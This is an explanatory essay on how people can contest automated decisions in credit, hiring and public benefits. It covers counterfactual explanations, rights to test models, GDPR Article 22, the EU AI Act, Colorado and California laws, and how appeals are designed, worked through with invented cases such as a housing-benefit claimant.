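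Checking each characteristic separately isn't enough either. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept a white man with the same record. The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten characteristics, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them, even if each has only one alternative value. A model can also discriminate through a substitute, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Changing the applicant's race on the form would then make no difference.

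Even the right counterfactual is sometimes not enough for an appeal. One discrimination claim concerned Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, and the personality tests that employers used for low-skilled service jobs. It would have helped him to know that a better score would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to connect his score to his disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work.

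Wrong inferences can be even harder to find. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. The prediction is reasonable for most vegans, who tend to get less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case comes with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%, which takes some medical knowledge.

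Huang and Grote propose letting people question the model several times and choose the questions themselves. Behm could have tested his personality score, and Yaojun the effect of his diet. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would also provide caseworkers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. They present this as a practical suggestion and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

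### Why a suspicious explanation proves so little

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) sets out formally what a successful challenge must show. For a loan, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank can't observe y in advance, so it relies on facts about her, x. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those facts repays, and let τ be the probability above which the bank lends. The bank has only an estimate of p(x), written p̂, and a file recording x, written x̃, which may contain mistakes.

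There are then three decisions to compare:

- the decision that is right about her: lend if y = 1
- the decision that the true facts support: lend if p(x) > τ
- the decision the bank makes: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ.

A decision is "normatively contestable" if the bank's answer differs from the first of these, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second. Aisha's refusal is epistemically contestable because she meets the bank's own standard on the true facts, but not on the facts in its file. If another applicant is refused on an accurate file and a fair estimate but would have repaid, her refusal is only normatively contestable, which is much harder to prove before she has had a loan to repay.

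A counterfactual does not prove that a decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £39,900 and would have accepted her at £40,000. If two people this similar should get the same answer, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be accepting the person on £40,000. The paper calls this an error "somewhere" near the applicant, and most models have errors somewhere. Sometimes the difference in treatment is justified, as when a lender refuses someone aged 17 and accepts someone aged 18.

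The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that could better support an appeal. The most familiar is an error in the file whose correction would reverse the result. To check whether it would, Aisha needs to see her data and run the corrected version through the model.

Disagreement among equally good models can also support an appeal. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. If 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant a loan and 30 accept her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Assuming her data are accurate, a model picked from them at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The paper presents this disagreement as evidence that can justify a reversal, but it seems better suited to triggering a review, because the bank can reply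 that most of its models refused her, and the 30% figure doesn't show which side is mistaken.

The third kind is a relevant fact that the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and Ruth might produce her employer's letter about four-weekly pay. The paper proves that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses all of it perfectly. But most of the bail judges who had extra information did worse than the algorithm, so a reviewer who gets new evidence won't necessarily improve the decision.

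This account is designed to hold organisations to their own standards. It does not consider whether those standards are just, so a bank could satisfy the account while using a protected characteristic that helps to predict repayment. Someone who suspects that a decision relied on an unlawful criterion needs another way to find out.

### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that a person who has only an explanation may understand a decision and still have no means of checking it. He proposes letting anyone who receives an adverse decision test the software with changed inputs and use the results as evidence, without having to file a lawsuit first. The person would choose which inputs to change, whereas the organisation chooses which counterfactuals it sends.

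A person affected by an automated decision would have 30 days to request access to a separate testing version of the model that decided her case. She could make up to 50 queries and would see scores, but not the code or the training data. In Stewart's example, software gives Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. In the testing version, she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This doesn't get her the job, but it gives her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer has to justify the difference. Smaller changes could also be grounds for an appeal, such as a move of more than 15 percentile points.

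Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference.

These figures are weak evidence that access helps claimants win. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and companies facing damaging documents tend to settle, as Stewart acknowledges. He classified all the cases himself, and his tables differ slightly on how many failed. He also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so some may have been counted as having access because their cases were strong. He offers the figures as a diagnosis and rests his argument on fairness, on the principle that claimants shouldn't lose just because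 they couldn't get the evidence.

Aisha needs only one query, so fifty would be plenty for her. Someone looking for combined discrimination would use them up quickly. With ten characteristics, changing each one separately takes 10 queries and changing every pair takes another 45. An individual also can't easily discover a pattern that shows up only across many applicants. In a case that Stewart cites, the American employment regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after comparing results across applicants and finding that the company's software filtered out older ones.

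### Cheats, trade secrets and tired claimants

People who know how a system works may use that knowledge to get results they don't deserve. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to do this, so disclosure could increase inequality. Stewart answers that limited testing after a refusal reveals too little to map the whole system. He points out that American regulators have used fair housing tests since 1968 despite similar worries. For fraud detection, he would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

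The risk depends on whether the organisation checks the facts itself. A dishonest claimant gains little from knowing that the council averages wages, because her employer reports them, but she gains much more from knowing that the software never checks foreign accounts. The council can safely publish the averaging rule and keep its list of fraud checks confidential.

Companies could also cheat by making their software behave well during tests and discriminate the rest of the time, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and require companies to keep records of how their systems handle test queries.

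Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Testing avoids part of this problem because it shows what the software does without revealing the code. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to deal with the rest before buying, by writing contestability into the contract and refusing to let suppliers use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. An agency has much more leverage at that point than it will once its benefits office depends on the product.

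The burden on the claimant is harder to remove. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes often can't afford a lawyer and may find the paperwork confusing. Ruth has nine days before her rent is due. If the council gives her a testing tool and 50 queries, it also gives her more work. A caseworker could help, but the council may have automated to save caseworkers' time. The council should therefore tell her, without being asked, whatever it can easily state, such as her data and the rule, and reserve testing for suspicions that this information can't settle.

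### What European law requires

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask whether an organisation has made a solely automated decision about her and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

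The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court linked the explanation to her right under Article 22 to contest the decision. It added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

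That last suggestion allows counterfactuals, including the kind from which Aisha would have learned nothing. But Article 15 also entitles people to the personal data an organisation holds about them. The two rights are much more useful together, because Aisha could ask for her file and find the car loan.

The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. National law can't automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This protects real secrets, but it may add months to a dispute over a €10 contract. Even when no trade secret is involved, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request, which would be too late for Ruth's rent.

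Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation that applies even if a person made the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for credit, recruitment and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

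Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The EU has since amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendments delay Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and don't change dates they don't address. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears to be unchanged.

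It may still apply to few systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems put into service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, that excludes every credit model banks use today until someone redesigns it. Courts may read these provisions more generously, but an applicant refused a loan this year would be safer relying on the GDPR.

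Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. That duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it also doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, someone could have a right under the Act to an explanation of a system even though the Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her it was used.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU guidelines to make explanations actionable and connect them to enforcement and redress.

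### What the council could do without being told

An agency doesn't have to wait for these laws. Landau and colleagues recommend keeping every version of a system, with its settings, so that the same inputs give the same result when someone challenges a decision. Otherwise, Ruth could test the software in July and learn nothing about what it did in May. This is a particular problem with language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

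They also insist that software must not replace the criteria set by law. If the law asks whether a treatment is medically necessary, a patient must be able to offer evidence of necessity that the program doesn't consider. If a system turns out not to be contestable enough, the agency should be able to stop using it, even after spending a lot of money on it.

Most of what Ruth needs to know could fit in a one-page letter. It would say that the council's software stopped her benefit because her employer's record showed £1,600 for May, twice the £800 she had declared. It would also explain that the software compared monthly totals, quote the scheme's rule on averaging, and tell her to send her payslips to a named office by a given date. Anyone drafting the letter would have to put the software's rule next to the scheme's, and might notice the mistake before sending it.

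## Who hears the appeal, and what that reviewer may do

Ruth sends her payslips to the office named in the letter. Whether this gets her money back before the rent is due depends on how the council designed its appeals process. An otherwise generous process can still fail her if, for example, the deadline has already passed or the reviewer can't change the result.

### Rules, standards and rights to a result

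Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify rights to contest along two dimensions. One runs from rules, which specify exactly what an organisation must do, to standards, which leave room for judgement. The other runs from rights to a procedure to rights that also govern the result. Ruth's council could promise her any of these:

| | A right to a procedure | A right to a result |
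|---|---|---|
| Rule | An officer will reread her file within 14 days | The council will restore her benefit if her average wages over the year are below the limit |
| Standard | The council will give her a fair and prompt review | The council will restore her benefit if stopping it was unreasonable |

Ruth can enforce a 14-day rule without a lawyer, because she only has to count the days. But the council can comply by sending everyone a refusal on the thirteenth day. A standard of fairness would rule that out, though she would then have to argue with the organisation she is challenging about what is fair.

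A right to a procedure may be enough for Ruth, because the housing benefit scheme already determines what she should receive. A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position, because usually no law entitles her to the job. A reviewer can listen to her carefully, then apply the employer's foolish but lawful criterion and reject her again.

Article 22 of the GDPR is mainly a procedural standard. When an organisation makes a solely automated decision about someone on the basis of a contract or their consent, that person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. The article doesn't specify when a challenge should succeed. When a separate law authorises the decision, as it might for a public benefit, that law must provide its own safeguards.

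The American Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also studied, is much more exact. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, and she needn't pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

When Kaminski and Urban wrote, American proposals for regulating AI relied mostly on systemic measures such as audits and impact assessments. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, including those made by private companies, and think it would fit a long American tradition of thought about due process. Audits and appeals serve different purposes. Ruth would need an appeal, not an audit, to get her May rent paid, but that appeal may not change the software.

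Colorado has since kept the individual right and dropped most of the systemic measures. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess their systems every year. The state repealed that law before it took effect, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. The replacement requires notice, an explanation, a way to correct data and a human review. A company can therefore comply without checking whether its software treats one group worse than another, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

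### How a token human can remove the right

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Suppose the council employs an officer to confirm each stop, and he confirms one every ten seconds. If his click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Ruth loses the article's protection, including the right to a proper review. She would then be better off without the officer, because he catches almost no errors.

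European data protection regulators have tried to prevent token human review. Their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR requires the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts can still disagree about whether someone's involvement was meaningful. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's staff had played a real part in dismissing drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, but an appeal court decided in 2023 that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

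The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related way around Article 22 in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions, but a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer properly for the result, because the agency would have fallen outside Article 22 and the bank didn't know how the agency had produced the score.

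If a contractor supplied the score that marked Ruth's income as suspicious, and the council nearly always followed it, the score could itself count as the decision. It is less clear that the judgment helps if the software and the officer both belong to the council. But it suggests that courts should look at how much the machine's output determines the result, whoever formally decides.

Deference to the software is hard to measure from outside, because an officer who nearly always agrees with it isn't necessarily deferring. The council could find out by putting some files with known mistakes into his queue and counting how many he confirms.

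The UK changed its version of the GDPR in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now use software alone for most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided they inform her and let her respond, have a human intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For Ruth, this amounts to the appeal-only arrangement with a legal guarantee that a person will step in if she asks.

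The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so approving a decision with a ten-second click shouldn't count as involvement. But ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful, and a government under pressure to cut costs could require very little.

The European Commission proposed a looser rule for the EU too. Article 22 is currently a general ban with listed exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission's Digital Omnibus would move away from the ban and make automated decisions easier. In spring 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states had dropped it. The amendments that became law in July concern the AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that legislators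 had separated them from the data protection proposals because the AI Act's deadlines were closer. Article 22 therefore appears to be unchanged.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, define human involvement more closely. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business can still avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, but only one who meets all three conditions.

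Colorado's new law, by contrast, covers any decision that software "materially influences", meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that a company therefore can't avoid the law by having someone review each output. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the applicants an AI tool ranks highest. The ranking may count as a material influence even though she makes the final choice.

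Two sets of government rules also cover decisions that are not "solely automated". Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 covers AI that is a principal basis for a significant federal decision, whether or not a person oversees it.

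A test of influence seems better than a test of sole automation, because the council gains nothing by adding an employee who approves every automated decision. But the influence test also covers many more decisions, which makes review more expensive, and legislators may limit the right in other ways. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires companies to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. A company could try to claim that exclusion for software like the program that flagged Ruth as possibly hiding income.

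The Colorado law covers decisions about public benefits, but Ruth's council would probably be exempt even if it were in Colorado. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law advises that the statute doesn't apply to state and local governments, though the department encourages them to comply voluntarily.

### Who may appeal, and by when

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain about a decision to remove a post or close an account. Under Article 20, a person who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so reviewers can hear about mistakes of both kinds. In housing benefit, by contrast, only people who lose money have a reason to appeal, so the reviewer sees payments that the software wrongly stopped but hardly ever those it wrongly allowed.

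Letting someone else appeal for the claimant also matters. The EU's Platform Work Directive allows workers' representatives to request a review on a worker's behalf, in accordance with national law or practice. A union for school kitchen staff might notice that the council had stopped several members' benefits in the same month, and could write one good appeal to use for all of them.

The deadline for an appeal should run from the day a person learns the reasons for the decision. Colorado gives companies 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it. The statute sets no deadline for requesting a review, but if a company allowed 30 days from the decision, an applicant could receive the explanation on the day her time ran out. Ruth's council could avoid this by counting from the day she gets its letter, and it could accept late appeals from people who were ill or couldn't get help.

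Colorado gives people no right to opt out of automated decisions beforehand, while California gives them one but exempts businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). In California, then, the business chooses which to offer. An appeal probably helps more people, because few know in advance that the software will get their case wrong. It is less useful to someone who can't wait, or who objects to the use of the software whatever it decides.

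### Whether the decision waits for the appeal

Ruth needs her benefit to pay her rent, so if it stops before someone has heard her appeal, she may win six weeks later and still have lost her home. For much the same reason, the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare payments.

Continuing to pay has a cost, because some people who appeal aren't entitled to the money. Suppose the council never recovers an average of £450 from each of them. Suppose also that losing payments during an appeal does £2,000 of harm to each claimant who was entitled to them. If p is the share of appellants who are entitled, the council does less harm by continuing to pay when:

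p × £2,000 > (1 − p) × £450

This is true when p is above about 18%. If 30 out of 100 appellants are entitled, the council should keep paying them all.

But the policy can change who appeals. If 100 more people appeal only to keep the money for six weeks, the entitled share falls to 15%, and stopping the payments becomes the less harmful choice. To discourage such appeals without punishing Ruth, the council could ask for some evidence, such as a payslip, before it resumes payment. It could also reduce both kinds of harm by deciding appeals faster.

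Most laws on automated decisions, including Article 22, the UK Act, the Digital Services Act's complaint rules, the Platform Work Directive and the Colorado statute, let the original decision stand while someone reviews it. The Fair Credit Billing Act shows that a legislature can choose differently, since it lets customers withhold a disputed payment during the review, though withholding money from a bank is easier than making a council keep paying.

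A California law on dismissals allows something similar in individual cases. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the state's Labor Commissioner order an employer to maintain the status quo during an investigation. The protection isn't automatic, because a worker has to persuade an official to step in.

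Some decisions have to take effect before an appeal is heard. A platform that suspects someone of using a stolen account, for example, has good reason to lock it first. In hiring there may be nothing to suspend, and a successful appeal does little for the applicant once someone else has the job. An employer would therefore need to review rejections before filling the post.

### The council's own officer or an outsider

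The person who reads Ruth's payslips might be the officer who confirmed the stop, a colleague at the next desk, someone in a separate appeals team, or a tribunal judge whom the council can't promote or dismiss. The officer would have to admit a mistake to reverse the decision. His colleague wouldn't, but she may share his manager and targets.

Data protection law requires little independence of the reviewer. Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that made the decision, and the UK Act uses much the same wording. Colorado's statute lets the company designate the reviewer. The state's August 2026 draft rules went further, and the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) describes them as reinforcing the independence of the review. The department revised the draft before adopting final rules in November, so the requirement may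 have changed.

The Digital Services Act provides for both internal and external review. A user complains to the platform and, if that fails, can go to an independent certified dispute body, but the platform doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Ruth has a stronger form of external review, because people in England can already take housing benefit decisions to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of councils and whose rulings bind them. Rights to contest automated decisions add to older appeals like this one and matter most where no such appeal exists, as with a private loan or a job application.

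A council officer can open the software's records, see the two paydays and restore the payment the same afternoon, whereas a tribunal may take months. The tribunal is more useful if the council insists that comparing monthly totals is correct, since an officer is unlikely to overrule his employer's reading of the scheme. Offering the internal review first makes sense as long as it is short and Ruth can go to the tribunal if the council misses its deadline, because otherwise the council can delay until she gives up.

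### A fresh decision or a search for obvious error

A reviewer may decide the case afresh or, more deferentially, check only whether the first decision was reasonable or free of obvious error. Ruth might win either way, because ignoring the averaging rule is a plain legal mistake.

The difference matters more when the facts are in doubt. Suppose the software stops the benefit of Ruth's neighbour Omar because two credit records suggest that his former partner has moved back in. A deferential reviewer could find this conclusion reasonable given the records and uphold the decision. A reviewer deciding the case afresh would have to ask whether she lives there, and might learn that she uses the address only for her post.

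To learn that, the reviewer must be able to consider new evidence. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is fairly good on this point. It requires the reviewer to consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the system's limitations, and not "default to the system output". In Omar's case, the primary evidence might be a tenancy agreement rather than the software's summary of his credit records.

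California's SB 947 requires less. It bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on software, a human reviewer must "corroborate" the result, but the reviewer may use the same data the software used, and the instruction to corroborate encourages the reviewer to look for evidence that supports the result.

The law partly makes up for this by barring the employer from using an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence based on her timecards. The reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her. The employer also can't use the output when the case is unclear, whereas in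 many appeals the original decision would stand.

SB 947 requires a human to confirm the software's output but gives the worker no appeal. She receives a notice that a human confirmed the output and the contact details of someone who can tell her more, and she has a right to a description of her own data. She can tell that person that the reviewer overlooked her leave, but nobody has to reconsider the decision. If the dispute reaches a court or the Labor Commissioner and someone shows that the employer used such software, the employer has to prove that it followed the law. That could help workers considerably, because the employer holds most of the evidence.

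### What the reviewer can order

The officer who hears Ruth's appeal could have the power to:

- restore her benefit from now on
- pay what she has missed since May
- compensate her for the landlord's late fees
- remove the suspicion of undeclared income from her file
- send the case back for a new decision.

Sending the case back is the weakest of these options if the same software makes the new decision, because the software will compare the same two totals. Removing the suspicion may matter more than it seems, because if the mark stays on her file, the software could treat her as a suspect next year even though she won her appeal.

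Colorado's right to correct data would not help with that. It covers inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong wage, but excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so a person could not use it to correct a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate wage. She would need the human review for that, and Colorado gives its reviewers the power to modify or override the decision.

Neither Article 22 nor the UK Act lists what the human reviewer can order. The Platform Work Directive is clearer about remedies. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it quickly, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so what a worker can claim depends on whether and how her country has done so. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to reverse its decision without undue delay when a complaint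 shows sufficient grounds.

Reviewers also need protection from the consequences of using their powers. An officer who can legally restore any payment has less power in practice if his manager questions him each time he does.

### Reasons and a further appeal

If the reviewer turns Ruth down, she needs to know which argument failed. "We have reviewed your case and our decision is unchanged" would leave her guessing whether he read the payslips, misunderstood the scheme or thought she had a second job. Giving reasons would also make the refusal easier for a tribunal to check.

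The laws vary most in what follows the review.

| Law | Decisions covered | Who reviews | What the reviewer can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Someone at the organisation | Not specified | Complaint to a regulator, or court |
| UK Act of 2025 | The same, if no person was meaningfully involved | Someone at the organisation | Not specified | Complaint to the regulator, or court |
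| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Platforms' decisions about posts and accounts | The platform, under qualified staff | Reverse the decision | Reasons, then an independent body or court |
| Platform Work Directive | Important decisions about app workers that software makes or supports | The platform | Correct the decision or compensate | Written reply within two weeks, then court |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Those that software materially influences | A trained person whom the company designates | Approve, modify or override | Enforcement by the attorney general |

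Canada's directive and the American memorandum rely more on existing appeals. Canadian departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, and a person must make the final decision for systems in the top two of four impact levels. The American memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It gave them until April 2026 to comply and lets them use the processes they already have. Relying on an existing appeal process is sensible if the process is good, but it does nothing to improve a slow one.

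Colorado's law creates no new right to sue. If a company refuses to review a decision, only the attorney general can enforce the right to a review, and in most cases he must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature expected this work to need 0.4 of a full-time post in the 2026–27 financial year, though the law takes effect halfway through that year. With so little staff, the attorney general can pursue a pattern of refusals but not every person's complaint.

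The final rules make refusals harder to justify. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists what a company may consider in deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable: the potential harm to the person, the cost, the technical feasibility and whether it has qualified staff. The company needs specific evidence to support its decision. But staffing is partly the company's own choice, so a business that automated in order to dismiss its caseworkers could cite their absence as a reason to refuse a review.

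Companies reasonably complain about uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state hadn't published a quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asks for at least a year's delay, a grace period or staged deadlines. If the state chose stages, he would start with the most important duties, and he names human review as one.

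The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but nobody may enforce it yet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court decides that motion.

### Letting another AI hear the appeal

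The council could give Ruth's payslips to a second program instead of an officer. The program would answer within minutes, so she could pay her rent. It could also treat every claimant with four-weekly pay alike, whereas one officer might accept the employer's letter that another might ignore.

Its main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the program it is checking. Suppose 100 people appeal against wrongful stops, and a human officer would correct 50 of them. The second program corrects 80% of errors that have nothing to do with its own weaknesses, but none of those it shares with the first program, such as a misreading of the scheme. If s is the share of errors that the two programs have in common, it corrects:

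100 × (1 − s) × 0.8

The second program corrects 80 errors if it shares none with the first, compared with the officer's 50, but 40 if it shares half. It matches the officer when s, the share of errors the programs have in common, is 37.5%. A different supplier's model might share fewer errors with the first, but not if the council gave both programs the same wrong rule or the same incomplete records.

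The council could have the program review appeals first and a person hear anyone it turns down. When half the errors are shared, the program would correct 40 and leave 60. If all 60 people appealed again and the officer corrected half of their cases, he would add 30, for a total of 70. But some people will give up, and the two stages would correct more errors than the officer alone only if more than a third of the 60 appealed again.

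An automated refusal also leaves Ruth with no one accountable for the result, which matters most if the program decides she hid income.

Existing laws mostly keep a person involved. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, although software can do much of the work. The GDPR and the UK Act entitle people to human intervention where their safeguards apply. Colorado's August draft was stricter and would have barred the machine from helping to review its own decision, according to Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026). Such a ban would stop an officer from just asking the software whether it had been right, which is a risk with language models that produce persuasive explanations.

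The nearest working example is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, available since November 2025 for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Software can evidently do much of an adjudicator's work in documents-only cases, but these parties chose the service, and the software isn't checking another program's decision.

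For Ruth's council, the safest use of an automated reviewer may be to let it grant appeals but never refuse them. The reviewer would restore payments at once in clear cases and pass all the others to an officer, without making anyone appeal twice. In the example above, the two stages would correct all 70 errors because nobody would drop out between them. The officer would have more time for each file, and a person would be accountable for every refusal.

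The program would sometimes restore money to people who weren't entitled to it, and dishonest claimants might learn what kind of letter gets an appeal granted. The council could limit the damage by having the program rely on records that claimants can't alter, such as the payroll data from Ruth's employer, and by having an officer check a sample of the appeals it grants.

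## How many wrong decisions appeals correct

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the decisions that people appeal. The share of wrongful refusals that an appeals process corrects is therefore the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose Ruth's council wrongly refuses or stops benefit in 1,000 cases a year. If 12% of these people appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of the decisions they look at, the council corrects:

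1,000 × 0.12 × 0.80 = 96

The other 904 wrong decisions stand. Better reviewers wouldn't help much, because even perfect ones would correct only the 120 that people appeal. If twice as many people appealed wrong decisions, the existing reviewers would correct 192.

### Appeals that create new errors

People whom the council rightly refused can also appeal, and some of them will win. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq warns that appeals could therefore increase the total number of errors. He imagines wealthy parents persuading fallible reviewers to raise low exam grades that their children deserved.

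If the council also correctly refused 10,000 people and 5% of them appealed, reviewers would look at 500 correct refusals. Wrongly reversing 25% of those would create 125 new errors. Appeals correct only 96 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, so the total number of errors would rise from 1,000 to 1,029. With the other figures unchanged, appeals would reduce the total only if reviewers wrongly reversed fewer than about 19% of the correct refusals they looked at.

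All these figures are invented. To replace them with real ones, the council would have to know how many of its refusals are wrong, how many people in each group appeal, and how often reviewers decide each group's appeals correctly. From its own records, it would know only that there were 620 appeals and 221 reversals, not which reversals were mistakes. It could learn more by having experienced staff carefully decide a random sample of refusals again, including those nobody appealed, and then checking what happened to each one.

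If the council again counts a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, correcting 96 wrongful refusals easily outweighs adding 125 wrongful payments. Huq's warning also applies less to very bad software. He reports that about 85% of the fraud flags from Michigan's MiDAS system were false, so reviewers could hardly have made its results less accurate.

Huq's point about who benefits is harder to answer. In 2020, the organisation that runs the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students from coursework and past data. If a method like this favours wealthy schools, many of their students get grades that are too high, which no student appeals. These students' families are also better able to contest grades that are too low. Since students compete for university places, poorer students could be worse off with appeals than without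 them.

Claimants don't compete for housing benefit in this way, so one person's successful appeal takes nothing from Ruth. But appeals can spread errors less evenly between groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 wrongful refusals fall on people with savings and educated friends, of whom 20% appeal, and half on people with neither, of whom 4% appeal. At the same 80% success rate, the council corrects 80 errors in the better-off group and 16 in the other. Both groups started with 500 errors, but the better-off group ends with 420 and the other with 484.

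Another reason Huq prefers an audit or an ombudsman to individual challenges is that some groups appeal less than others. For housing benefit, these numbers seem to be a stronger reason to help more of the second group appeal, since abolishing appeals would make the groups equal only by leaving another 96 people without their money.

### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best real figures come from American health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide cover for a fixed payment per member. These insurers usually require prior authorisation for expensive treatment, meaning they must agree to pay before the patient receives it.

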